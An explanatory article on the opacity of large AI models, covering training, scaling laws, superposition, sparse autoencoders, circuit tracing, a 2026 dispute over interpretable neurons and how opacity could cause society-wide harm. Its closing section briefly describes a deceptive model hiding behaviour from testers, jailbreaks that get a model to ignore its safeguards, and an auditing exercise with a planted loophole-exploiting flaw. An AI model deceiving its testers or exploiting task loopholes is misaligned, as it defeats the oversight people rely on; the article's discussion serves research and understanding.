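# Societal-scale risks from deploying AI systems whose internal workings are poorly understood

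## What is it about these AI systems that nobody understands?

General-purpose AI models are large neural networks that companies train on broad collections of text, images and other data, and that people use for many different tasks. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and AI agents, which carry out work on a computer with little supervision. Almost a billion people were using them at the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Developers can describe in detail how they made a model, but they usually cannot explain why it gave one particular answer and not another. This inability to explain a system's outputs is called opacity.

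Much of the public worry about AI concerns false information, lost jobs and the concentration of wealth. Technologies that engineers understood well have contributed to all of these before, so it is not obvious how much the lack of understanding adds to these risks. Answering that requires first identifying what researchers don't yet understand, because they already know a good deal about these systems.

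### How training produces a model

A neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps, each carried out by a unit called a neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and, in one common design, outputs the sum if it is above zero and 0 otherwise. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so the neuron outputs 0. If the second weight were 1, it would output 4. The neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and a large model has billions of weights. Most leading models use a layout called the transformer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its distinctive part is an "attention" mechanism that picks out which pieces of the input matter most for the current calculation.

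Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The documentation for OpenAI's *gpt oss*, a family of models that anyone can download, lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Given some text, a model calculates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

At the start of training, the network's weights are random and its predictions are worthless. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the loop that improves them. The network predicts each token of a real text from the tokens before it, a formula scores the prediction, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the real text more probable. The score for one token is its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average surprisal over the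 text. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 201,088 tokens has a surprisal of about 17.6 bits for every token. If the trained network gives "Paris" a probability of one half after "The capital of France is", the surprisal of "Paris" is 1 bit.

For the adjustment, a procedure called backpropagation works out how much a slight change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers it:

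new weight = old weight − step size × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whatever grammar, geography or arithmetic helps to lower the loss ends up somewhere among the weights, though nobody programs in concepts such as "capital city" or chooses how they are stored.

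This first stage, pretraining, yields a model that continues text. A second stage makes it useful as an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a scoring procedure rewards or penalises it, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. A check of the final answer rewards a lucky shortcut as much as sound reasoning, so here too the developers set the target and leave the method open. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), puts it this way: "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

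### What researchers know and what they do not

Developers can see every part of the process that trains a model. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list its ingredients as the architecture, the data, the objective and the rule for updating the weights. All of these are explicit, and a developer can record every weight at every moment of training. The obstacle to a theory, they argue, is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*", where "opacity" means that something is hidden from view. A fully visible system can still be opaque in the wider sense that people don't understand it. A model's weights determine how it will respond to any input, but reading all of them would not help someone understand why it refused a request.

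Researchers can also predict a model's average error, or loss, remarkably well. Within one family of architectures, the loss falls along a power law as developers add computing power, data or weights, so each tenfold increase cuts it by roughly the same proportion. A company can therefore train small models and estimate the loss of a large one before paying for it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), adds that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Researchers have not explained why the law takes this form or what sets its steepness. Simon and colleagues review several candidate theories and find none that reliably predicts the observed numbers in advance.

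Researchers know much less about why a model produces a particular output than about how it behaves on average. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a model summarising a financial document. Nobody can say precisely why it chose certain words, or why it made a mistake after getting many similar documents right. Interpretability researchers have made progress since then, but their explanations still cover only part of what a large model does. Asking the model for its reasons does not settle the matter, because its reply is another output of the same calculation. The same is true of the "chain of thought" that many recent models write out before they answer, which may match the real causes of the answer but has to be checked by other means.

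A model with a low average error can also still be wrong in particular places. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, for a class of transformers, if a model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence on which its perplexity is very low but its prediction is wrong. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss. A loss of 1 bit corresponds to a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The proof doesn't show how often users encounter such sequences.

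Testers also can't find the errors by trying every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, there are about 10^106 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and the larger gpt oss model accepts prompts of more than 100,000 tokens. Nearly all of the 20-token prompts are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^80 made sense, 10^26 would be left, and testing them at a billion per second would take about three billion years. Testers therefore have to rely on the model behaving similarly on similar prompts. It often does, but nobody can list all the cases where it doesn't.

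The next model's abilities are also uncertain, because a forecast of its loss doesn't show which skills it will have. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's response that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The blog also points out that the figure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. Most of that gain must have come from the later stage of training, which pretraining loss does not measure, though a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may blur the comparison. For models with downloadable weights, Ivanov,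 in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about half as fast at constant perplexity as they did for the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the closed models of the leading companies.

Even the rate at which loss falls can change abruptly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A scaling law relates loss to resources within one family of designs, so it does not predict when a company will find a better design or what the resulting model will be able to do.

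Researchers study these unknowns in two ways. Interpretability explains a model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it, for instance by switching off a group of neurons and observing how the output changes. Behavioural testing judges a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. Testing is more common and requires far fewer resources, but Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical test results may work quite differently, with one using a sound method and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. They use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what is known about how they do it.

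### Three kinds of opacity and a refused loan

People complain that an algorithm is a "black box" for largely unrelated reasons. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three, which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) labels intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity. Intentional opacity is secrecy. Illiterate opacity occurs when the audience lacks technical skill. Intrinsic opacity occurs when the system is so complex that even experts can't understand it.

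A bank that refuses someone a loan may have used a simple table of points for income and missed payments, and kept the table confidential so that applicants could not game it. The bank can explain its decision by disclosing the table to the applicant or, if it has good reason to keep the table secret, to an auditor.

Now suppose the bank publishes its method, a statistical formula with forty coefficients. The applicant still doesn't know why the application failed, though a statistician could show in a few minutes that two missed payments were the reason. The applicant needs an explanation in plain words, perhaps from a consumer adviser, or from the bank under a rule requiring it to give its reasons. Better mathematical education would also help, but more slowly.

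But if the bank fed three years of account records into a large neural network, it could give the best engineers available every weight and all the training data, and they might still be unable to explain the decision. Disclosure and education would not solve this problem. The bank could switch to a simpler model, which might be less accurate, or keep the network out of such decisions until interpretability research can explain them. Amodei notes that the law already requires mortgage lenders to be able to explain their decisions. Behavioural testing could usefully show whether the network turns down one group of people more often than another, but it would not tell this applicant why they were turned down.

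Secrecy and complexity both make the best-known commercial models hard to understand. The *International AI Safety Report* describes how little outsiders know about the way developers train, safeguard and evaluate their most advanced systems, partly because companies protect trade secrets. A legislature could reduce this secrecy by statute, but the complexity would remain, as it does in the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download.

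Other things that people rely on are opaque too. A computer program may be too large for any one person to understand, but programmers wrote its instructions, and a patient engineer can trace a wrong output back to the line that caused it. Regulators can approve a medicine before anyone knows how it works, but its makers have tested one fixed substance against a particular illness in a defined group of patients. A general-purpose model takes requests about anything. A human expert's brain is harder to inspect than a neural network, whose internal states researchers can read and alter at will. People still trust experts because long experience has taught them how humans go wrong, and because they can question or sue an expert. An expert's mistakes also stay mostly within one practice, while a company can run the same model in millions of places at once.

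### When a harm is societal in scale

Because of that difference in reach, the opacity of AI models might concern a whole society as well as the person refused a loan. A societal-scale risk is a risk of harm so widespread that it affects a society as a whole, even if each harm is small. This usage comes from *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy by the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. *TASRA* distinguishes harms to individuals from harms to an entire society, but counts individual harms as societal once they are "sufficiently widespread". Weeks earlier, leading AI scientists and executives had signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Critch and Russell's definition includes extinction, but also much slower and less dramatic harms.

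AI can cause harm that is hard to notice in individual cases but serious across a population, as lead in food can. The amount of lead in any one meal is too small for the eater to notice, but over years it can harm a population's mental health and weaken the institutions that depend on it. As an invented example for AI, suppose a billion people each asked a model one medical question a week, and one answer in 10,000 were dangerously wrong. Hardly any users would have cause to complain, but 100,000 people a week would receive dangerous advice. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "systemic risks" for harms that arise from widespread deployment. The European Union's AI Act uses the same term to mean something closer to large-scale harm from the most capable models.

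Critch and Russell sort risks by accountability, meaning whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one, and whether they intended it. The first of their six types, diffusion of responsibility, covers harm for which no one is primarily responsible. In their example, the 2010 "flash crash", trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. Trading programs of that period consisted largely of rules that their owners had written and could read. But no one had foreseen how the programs would interact, so even a full explanation of each one might not have prevented the crash.

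## How much of a large model can researchers explain today?

Nobody can fully explain any large language model. Researchers can attach short descriptions to many of a model's parts, and for some simple prompts they can trace the main steps that lead to the answer. They disagree about how much of the model this explains. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of the neurons in one capable model, counted in a particular way, have a single main job. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates a different quantity, the share of the best models' inner workings that anyone understands, and puts it below 0.01%, according to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

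### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

To study a neuron, a researcher runs many texts or images through the network, notes which ones produce the neuron's highest outputs, and looks for what those inputs have in common. Sometimes the answer is obvious, but one well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated.

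Early attempts to label neurons automatically had little success. OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model, and checked how well each explanation predicted the neuron's activity. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

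The leading explanation for these poor results was the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept to a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates this with three neurons. The first and second firing together might mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, but 10,000 form about 50 million. Each neuron then helps represent thousands of concepts, so it looks incoherent when studied alone.

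Interpretability researchers usually describe superposition in terms of directions. The activity of *n* neurons is a list of *n* numbers, which is a point in a space of *n* dimensions, and a feature is a direction in that space. Only *n* directions can all be at right angles to one another, but a space with many dimensions has room for vastly more directions that are nearly so. A small case shows the cost. Two numbers can hold three features, A, B and C, if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

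A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later neuron can measure a feature's strength by multiplying the activity by that feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results. If only A is present, the reading for A is 1 and the readings for B and C are −0.5. A neuron that turns negative sums into 0 removes both false readings. But if A and B are present together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore saves space but causes interference, so it works best when features rarely occur together. Most concepts rarely do. For example, few sentences are about both bread and backpropagation.

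Superposition became a central concern of the field. In July 2024, a contributor to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread recalled that a year earlier it would have been the most important open problem on the list. But superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, and the 2026 dispute is largely about whether it is the actual cause.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features as overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions before they can read anything. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second and simpler network that learns to rewrite the first one's activity as a short list of active features. It works as follows:

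1. Researchers run text through the model and record the activity at one layer for millions of tokens. Each record, *x*, might be a list of 4,000 numbers.
2. An encoder turns *x* into a much longer list, *f*, of perhaps 100,000 numbers, none of them negative. Each number is the strength of one candidate feature.
3. A decoder holds one direction of fixed length for every feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to give a reconstruction, *x̂*.
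4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following sum as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the real activity and the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could copy *x* by switching on thousands of features at once, which would explain nothing.

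Researchers choose *λ*, the weight of the penalty, and their choice affects which features they find. Suppose the autoencoder can reconstruct some activity with an error of 0.5 by using one feature at strength 5, or perfectly by using ten features whose strengths add up to 9. If *λ* is 0.2, the error plus the penalty is 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 for the single feature and 0 + 1.8 = 1.8 for the ten, so training favours the single feature. If *λ* is 0.1, the totals are 1.0 and 0.9, so training favours the ten.

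After training, researchers name each feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest. They can then raise or lower its strength inside the model and see whether the output changes as they would expect from the name. By mid-2024 they were extracting features from models with billions of weights.

The resulting features may not be the model's own parts. Barez and colleagues list several known faults of sparse autoencoders: some features never activate, some duplicate others, some split into narrower ones, and the set changes with the random numbers used to start the autoencoder's training. If two training runs on the same model produce different sets of features, researchers cannot treat either set as the list of concepts the model uses.

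Reconstructing a model's activity with an autoencoder also loses a lot of information. According to Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, replacing a model's real activity at one layer with an autoencoder's version usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, replied that converting prediction error into an equivalent amount of computing power is difficult and that nobody knew how to judge an autoencoder's quality, but guessed that the tools could be useful anyway. Better autoencoders have appeared since, but *Methodological disaster zone*, on the blog of Stanford linguist and computer scientist Chris Potts, points out that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model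 and steering its output.

A convincing label can also be meaningless. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found "activity" related to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in neural networks, where several common methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Such a network has learned nothing, so an explanation of what it has learned must come from the method or from patterns in the input data.

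### Tracing a circuit from Dallas to Austin

Even a correct list of features does not show how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. To find out, researchers look for circuits, which are groups of connected features or neurons that carry out a computation together. In a well-known example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link between the two cities.

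The researchers built a replacement model that used features in place of neurons. They found these features by training a variant of the sparse autoencoder to predict a layer's output from its input. They added a correction for the prediction errors so that the replacement gave exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one by multiplying the earlier feature's strength by the weight connecting the two, and discarded the features that made little difference.

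In the graph that remained, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", while "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city. Together these raised the score of "Austin". A weaker path ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used both methods. To check the graph, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features in the original model with "California" features. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it had used "Texas" as an intermediate step.

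Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure doesn't measure how much of the model they explained, because they chose the prompts and judged the insight themselves, and even a successful graph showed only part of the computation. The method leaves the corrections unexplained by design. It also takes as given where attention moves information, so a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why attention moved it there.

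Each graph also describes a single prompt. Researchers would like to read a model's weights the way an engineer reads a computer program, to learn what it will do with any input. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain why this would be hard even with a perfect list of features. Features pass information through a shared channel too narrow to keep them all apart, so large weights can connect unrelated features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Someone reading only the weights might mistake such a connection for part of a circuit.

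### The dispute over "already clean" neurons

Much of this work assumes that neurons are too tangled to study directly. Cammarata helped to establish that assumption but has since challenged it in an essay. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found what looked like a car feature spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons in InceptionV1, and they took this as evidence of superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later neuron reads the combination back out. In the new account, the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

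Cammarata blames ordinary design faults and weak tools for most of the confusion. When Cammarata and colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata later retrained the model with modern design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable, though the smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car instead of neurons for particular kinds.

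Cammarata did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Each neuron in this model multiplies two sums, so its output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counted each sign as a separate "pole". About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. A neuron with one main job at each pole still has two jobs, and if a neuron's poles varied independently, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

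The percentages also depend on what counts as one job for a neuron. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines, which a strict judge might count as separate subjects. Cammarata attributes most such cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first responds to one pattern during training and then to neighbouring ones as well. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The connection could look arbitrary to someone who had not watched the neuron develop. Cammarata calls the overall score a "broad pointer" and warns against relying on it too heavily.

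Looking at how a neuron affects the output, as well as at what activates it, can show what the activating inputs have in common. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), produced as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes one such neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The neuron is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron had not mentioned John.

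In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's general view but does not confirm the 90% figure, because Shone and Dunlap counted moments of activity, not neurons. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. They also usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts, so the knowledge that Austin is the capital of Texas, for example, is probably not stored in any one neuron.

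Superposition may also occur in one part of a model and not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons. Space is tighter in the residual stream, which in Llama-3.1-8B holds 4,096 numbers for each token, while 458,752 neurons read from it and write to it. An older study, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, also found differences between layers. In seven models with up to 6.9 billion weights, early layers represented many features by combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single feature. Readable neurons would not remove the problem of misleading connections that Turner and colleagues describe, because it arises in the residual stream that connects the neurons.

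### How many neurons matter at once

Researchers who can interpret single neurons still need to know how many to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model. Its neurons are divided into groups, called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to only a few experts. In every layer, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

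This small rise may be more significant than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as developers add computing power. If each tenfold increase in training compute cut loss by 11%, for example, a loss 2.9% higher would correspond to training with a little over 40% less compute. The result is still much better than the figures Bushnaq gave for autoencoders, though the comparison is loose, since removing weak activity is a milder change than replacing all activity with a reconstruction.

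The result also came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The study allowed a 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons each model needed to stay within that limit, rather than fixing the number of neurons. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. The same happened, less steeply, in the other three families of dense models, which do not divide their neurons into experts.

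| Model family | Weights, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need 33 days without a break to go through the 286,000 neurons behind a single token. Software can read the labels much faster, but someone still has to turn them into an explanation. Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions. inneratom-ai credits the research organisation Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be small and faithful to the model.

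The study also found two reasons for caution about the 320 neurons. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a "shared expert" that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under the original rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. That may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on what the token is.

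### Why 90% and under 0.01% can both be defended

Cammarata's critics mostly doubt how much follows from readable neurons. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Potts regards the essay as little more than a hunch and thinks it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He, Engels and colleagues had already explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that their team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Hilton objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

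Goodfire also has a commercial stake in the question. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Goodfire's stake is a reason to want independent replications, though Shone and Dunlap's results, from a different company's programme, give some support to a similar conclusion. Cammarata has since acknowledged that some readers took the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

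Those combinations explain much of the gap between the two percentages. A model's answers depend on how its neurons affect one another, and the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B form about 105 billion pairs. If researchers had a correct description of every neuron and also understood ten million of the pairs, they would have described 100% of the neurons but only about 0.01% of the pairs. Hilton arrived at 0.01% differently, and counting pairs is only one way to measure understanding. Many pairs have no effect worth explaining, while some effects need three or more neurons. Nobody knows the right total, so any percentage for the whole model depends heavily on what its author decides to count.

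Researchers may be unable to predict a model's output even if they have correctly described its parts and how they connect. Suppose they have labelled the neurons for "Texas" and "capital", and someone asks the model for the capital of the state containing Paris. There is a Paris in Texas, but researchers cannot tell from the labels whether the word "state" is enough to activate "Texas" or whether the French city will have the stronger influence. They would have to work through the competing influences or, more simply, run the model.

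Tigges and colleagues tested whether their descriptions of neurons could be used to predict activity, which many labelling studies don't do. AI agents experimented on neurons and described them in words. Using a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Because strong activity is rare, a model with that accuracy could still be wrong about most of the passages it picks out in ordinary text. If a neuron were strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the second model were right 95% of the time about both kinds of passage, then in a million passages it would correctly pick out 950 and wrongly pick out 49,950, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be right.

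The researchers also ran harder tests. In one, they switched off a neuron and replaced it with a simulation based only on its description. In the range where the neuron is most active, this repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. In another, a model used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are good evidence that the descriptions capture something real about the neurons. But the tests concern the activity of individual neurons, and a company deciding whether to deploy a model needs to predict what the whole model will do.

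### What a good measure would need

Barez and colleagues argue that the field needs standard ways to evaluate its claims, and they propose a framework for doing so. They warn that a partial or incorrect explanation can create false confidence in a model's safety. A measure that guards against this would have to cover faithfulness, completeness and predictive power.

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that the model performs, and not merely one that would give the same answer. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by switching off everything else and measuring how much of the behaviour survives:

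faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with everything off) ÷ (score of the full model − score with everything off)

For the Dallas prompt, the score could be the model's preference for "Austin" over "Sacramento". If the score is 5 in the full model, 4 with only the circuit on and 0 with every part off, the faithfulness is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. The result can depend on how researchers switch parts off, for instance by setting them to zero or to their average values, so they need to report the method too.

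A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. To check, researchers switch off the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. If the preference for "Austin" drops to 0, they have probably found all the important routes. If it stays at 3, the model can reach the answer by a route missing from the explanation. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which suggests that such routes are common. The explanation also has to be complete across prompts. To estimate how much of a whole model they can explain, researchers would need a random sample of what people ask it, because choosing prompts that look tractable would lead them to overestimate how much they understand.

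An explanation's predictive power matters most on inputs that differ from those used to find it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests harder ones, including gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and new patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. The post also proposes that an explanation should tell people more about what the model will do than they could guess from reading the prompt.

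Researchers could use surprisal, the measure of prediction error used in training, to measure how much an explanation helps predict a model's answers. Before anyone ran the model, two forecasters would assign probabilities to its possible answers, one using the prompt and the explanation and the other using only the prompt. If the first had given the model's actual answer a probability of one half and the second one eighth, their surprisals would be 1 bit and 3 bits, so the explanation would have reduced surprisal by 2 bits. Researchers would then average this difference over many unfamiliar prompts.

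The same tests should include controls. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to compare each explanation with explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is. If a method scores as well on a network with random weights as on a trained one, its score is not evidence of understanding. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% claim with its own labelling study. The study should help show how much of that figure depends on who decides what counts as one job.

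## How could a lack of understanding harm a whole society?

Amodei argues that many of the risks of AI come from opacity and would be much easier to address if researchers could interpret the models. Developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour that they can't predict. Opacity also makes it hard to prove that a danger exists. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of AI systems deceiving people or seeking power in truly real-world conditions, because nobody could read such intentions inside a model. People had only theoretical arguments to go on, which some found compelling and others laughable. A society will find it hard to agree to pay for preventing a danger if it can't settle whether the danger is real.

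Amodei has a commercial interest in this conclusion. According to the same essay, Anthropic planned to use interpretability to win business in industries that need explanations for decisions. But Jonathan Zittrain, a law and technology scholar who does not run an AI company, raised a similar worry six years earlier in *Intellectual Debt* (2019). He compared machine learning systems to a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy, except that the systems' answers "appear to be consistently right". People who accept such answers without looking for the reasons behind them build up what Zittrain calls intellectual debt.

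Medicine has long built up this kind of debt by using treatments before anyone could explain them. Chemists discovered aspirin in the late 19th century, but scientists couldn't explain how it worked until late in the 20th. Zittrain accepts that this practice has benefits, and patients would have gained nothing by waiting for the explanation. The harm comes later, when circumstances change and people lack a theory that would help them see that the old answer no longer holds. In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), Zittrain therefore urges people to worry about AI when it is right as well as when it is wrong. When a system keeps giving good answers, people build it into other systems and stop checking it.

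Poorly understood systems can also interact with each other, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems. Ten unexplained drugs can be combined in 45 pairs, and a hundred in 4,950. Software can interact badly too. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than $1.7 million for a book about flies. Every day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's program then set its own at 1.27059 times that new price, so both prices rose by about 27% a day. Eisen could work out both rules from the prices alone because each was a single multiplication. If the sellers had used neural networks with hundreds of inputs, he might never have found the cause.

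### From ignorance to harm

Arguments that poorly understood AI systems could harm a whole society involve four problems. Developers may fail to foresee errors, testers may fail to detect a model's tendencies, users may find its outputs too hard to check, and courts may be unable to assign responsibility because nobody can show what caused the harm.

MIT students altered the pixels of a cat photo so slightly that people saw no difference, but Google's image-recognition model classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. They also 3D-printed a turtle and painted it so that the model classified it as a rifle from every angle. Nobody could say exactly what the model relied on to recognise a cat, so nobody could list the changes that would mislead it. Amodei makes the same point about jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Developers can find a jailbreak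 only by trying it, but if they could see the model's inner workings, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. An unknown weakness like this becomes a problem for society when many organisations rely on the same model, because all of them are exposed to it.

A tendency is harder to notice than an error because each output can look fine on its own. Suppose a popular shopping assistant slightly favoured one manufacturer. Each recommendation would seem reasonable, but together they could shift a whole market. Deception is even harder to detect, because a deceptive model would hide the behaviour that testers were looking for. Amodei compares testing for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can be informative but is obviously unreliable.

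To see whether investigators could do better, Anthropic had one team plant a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The result is encouraging, but these teams knew there was a flaw to find. Investigators who find nothing in an ordinary model can't easily tell whether the model is sound or they missed a flaw.

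Checking a model's output takes time, and lawyers who didn't do it have filed briefs citing cases the model invented. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI specialists, thought that one such brief could easily cost $10,000. The lawyers could have looked up every citation, but checking finds fewer errors as models improve. If one citation in ten is false and each takes five minutes to look up, a lawyer finds an error for every 50 minutes of work. If only one in 1,000 is false, each error takes about 83 hours to find. Many lawyers would stop checking, although each false citation would do as much damage as before. If they could tell whether a model was recalling a real case or inventing one, they would need to check only the doubtful citations.

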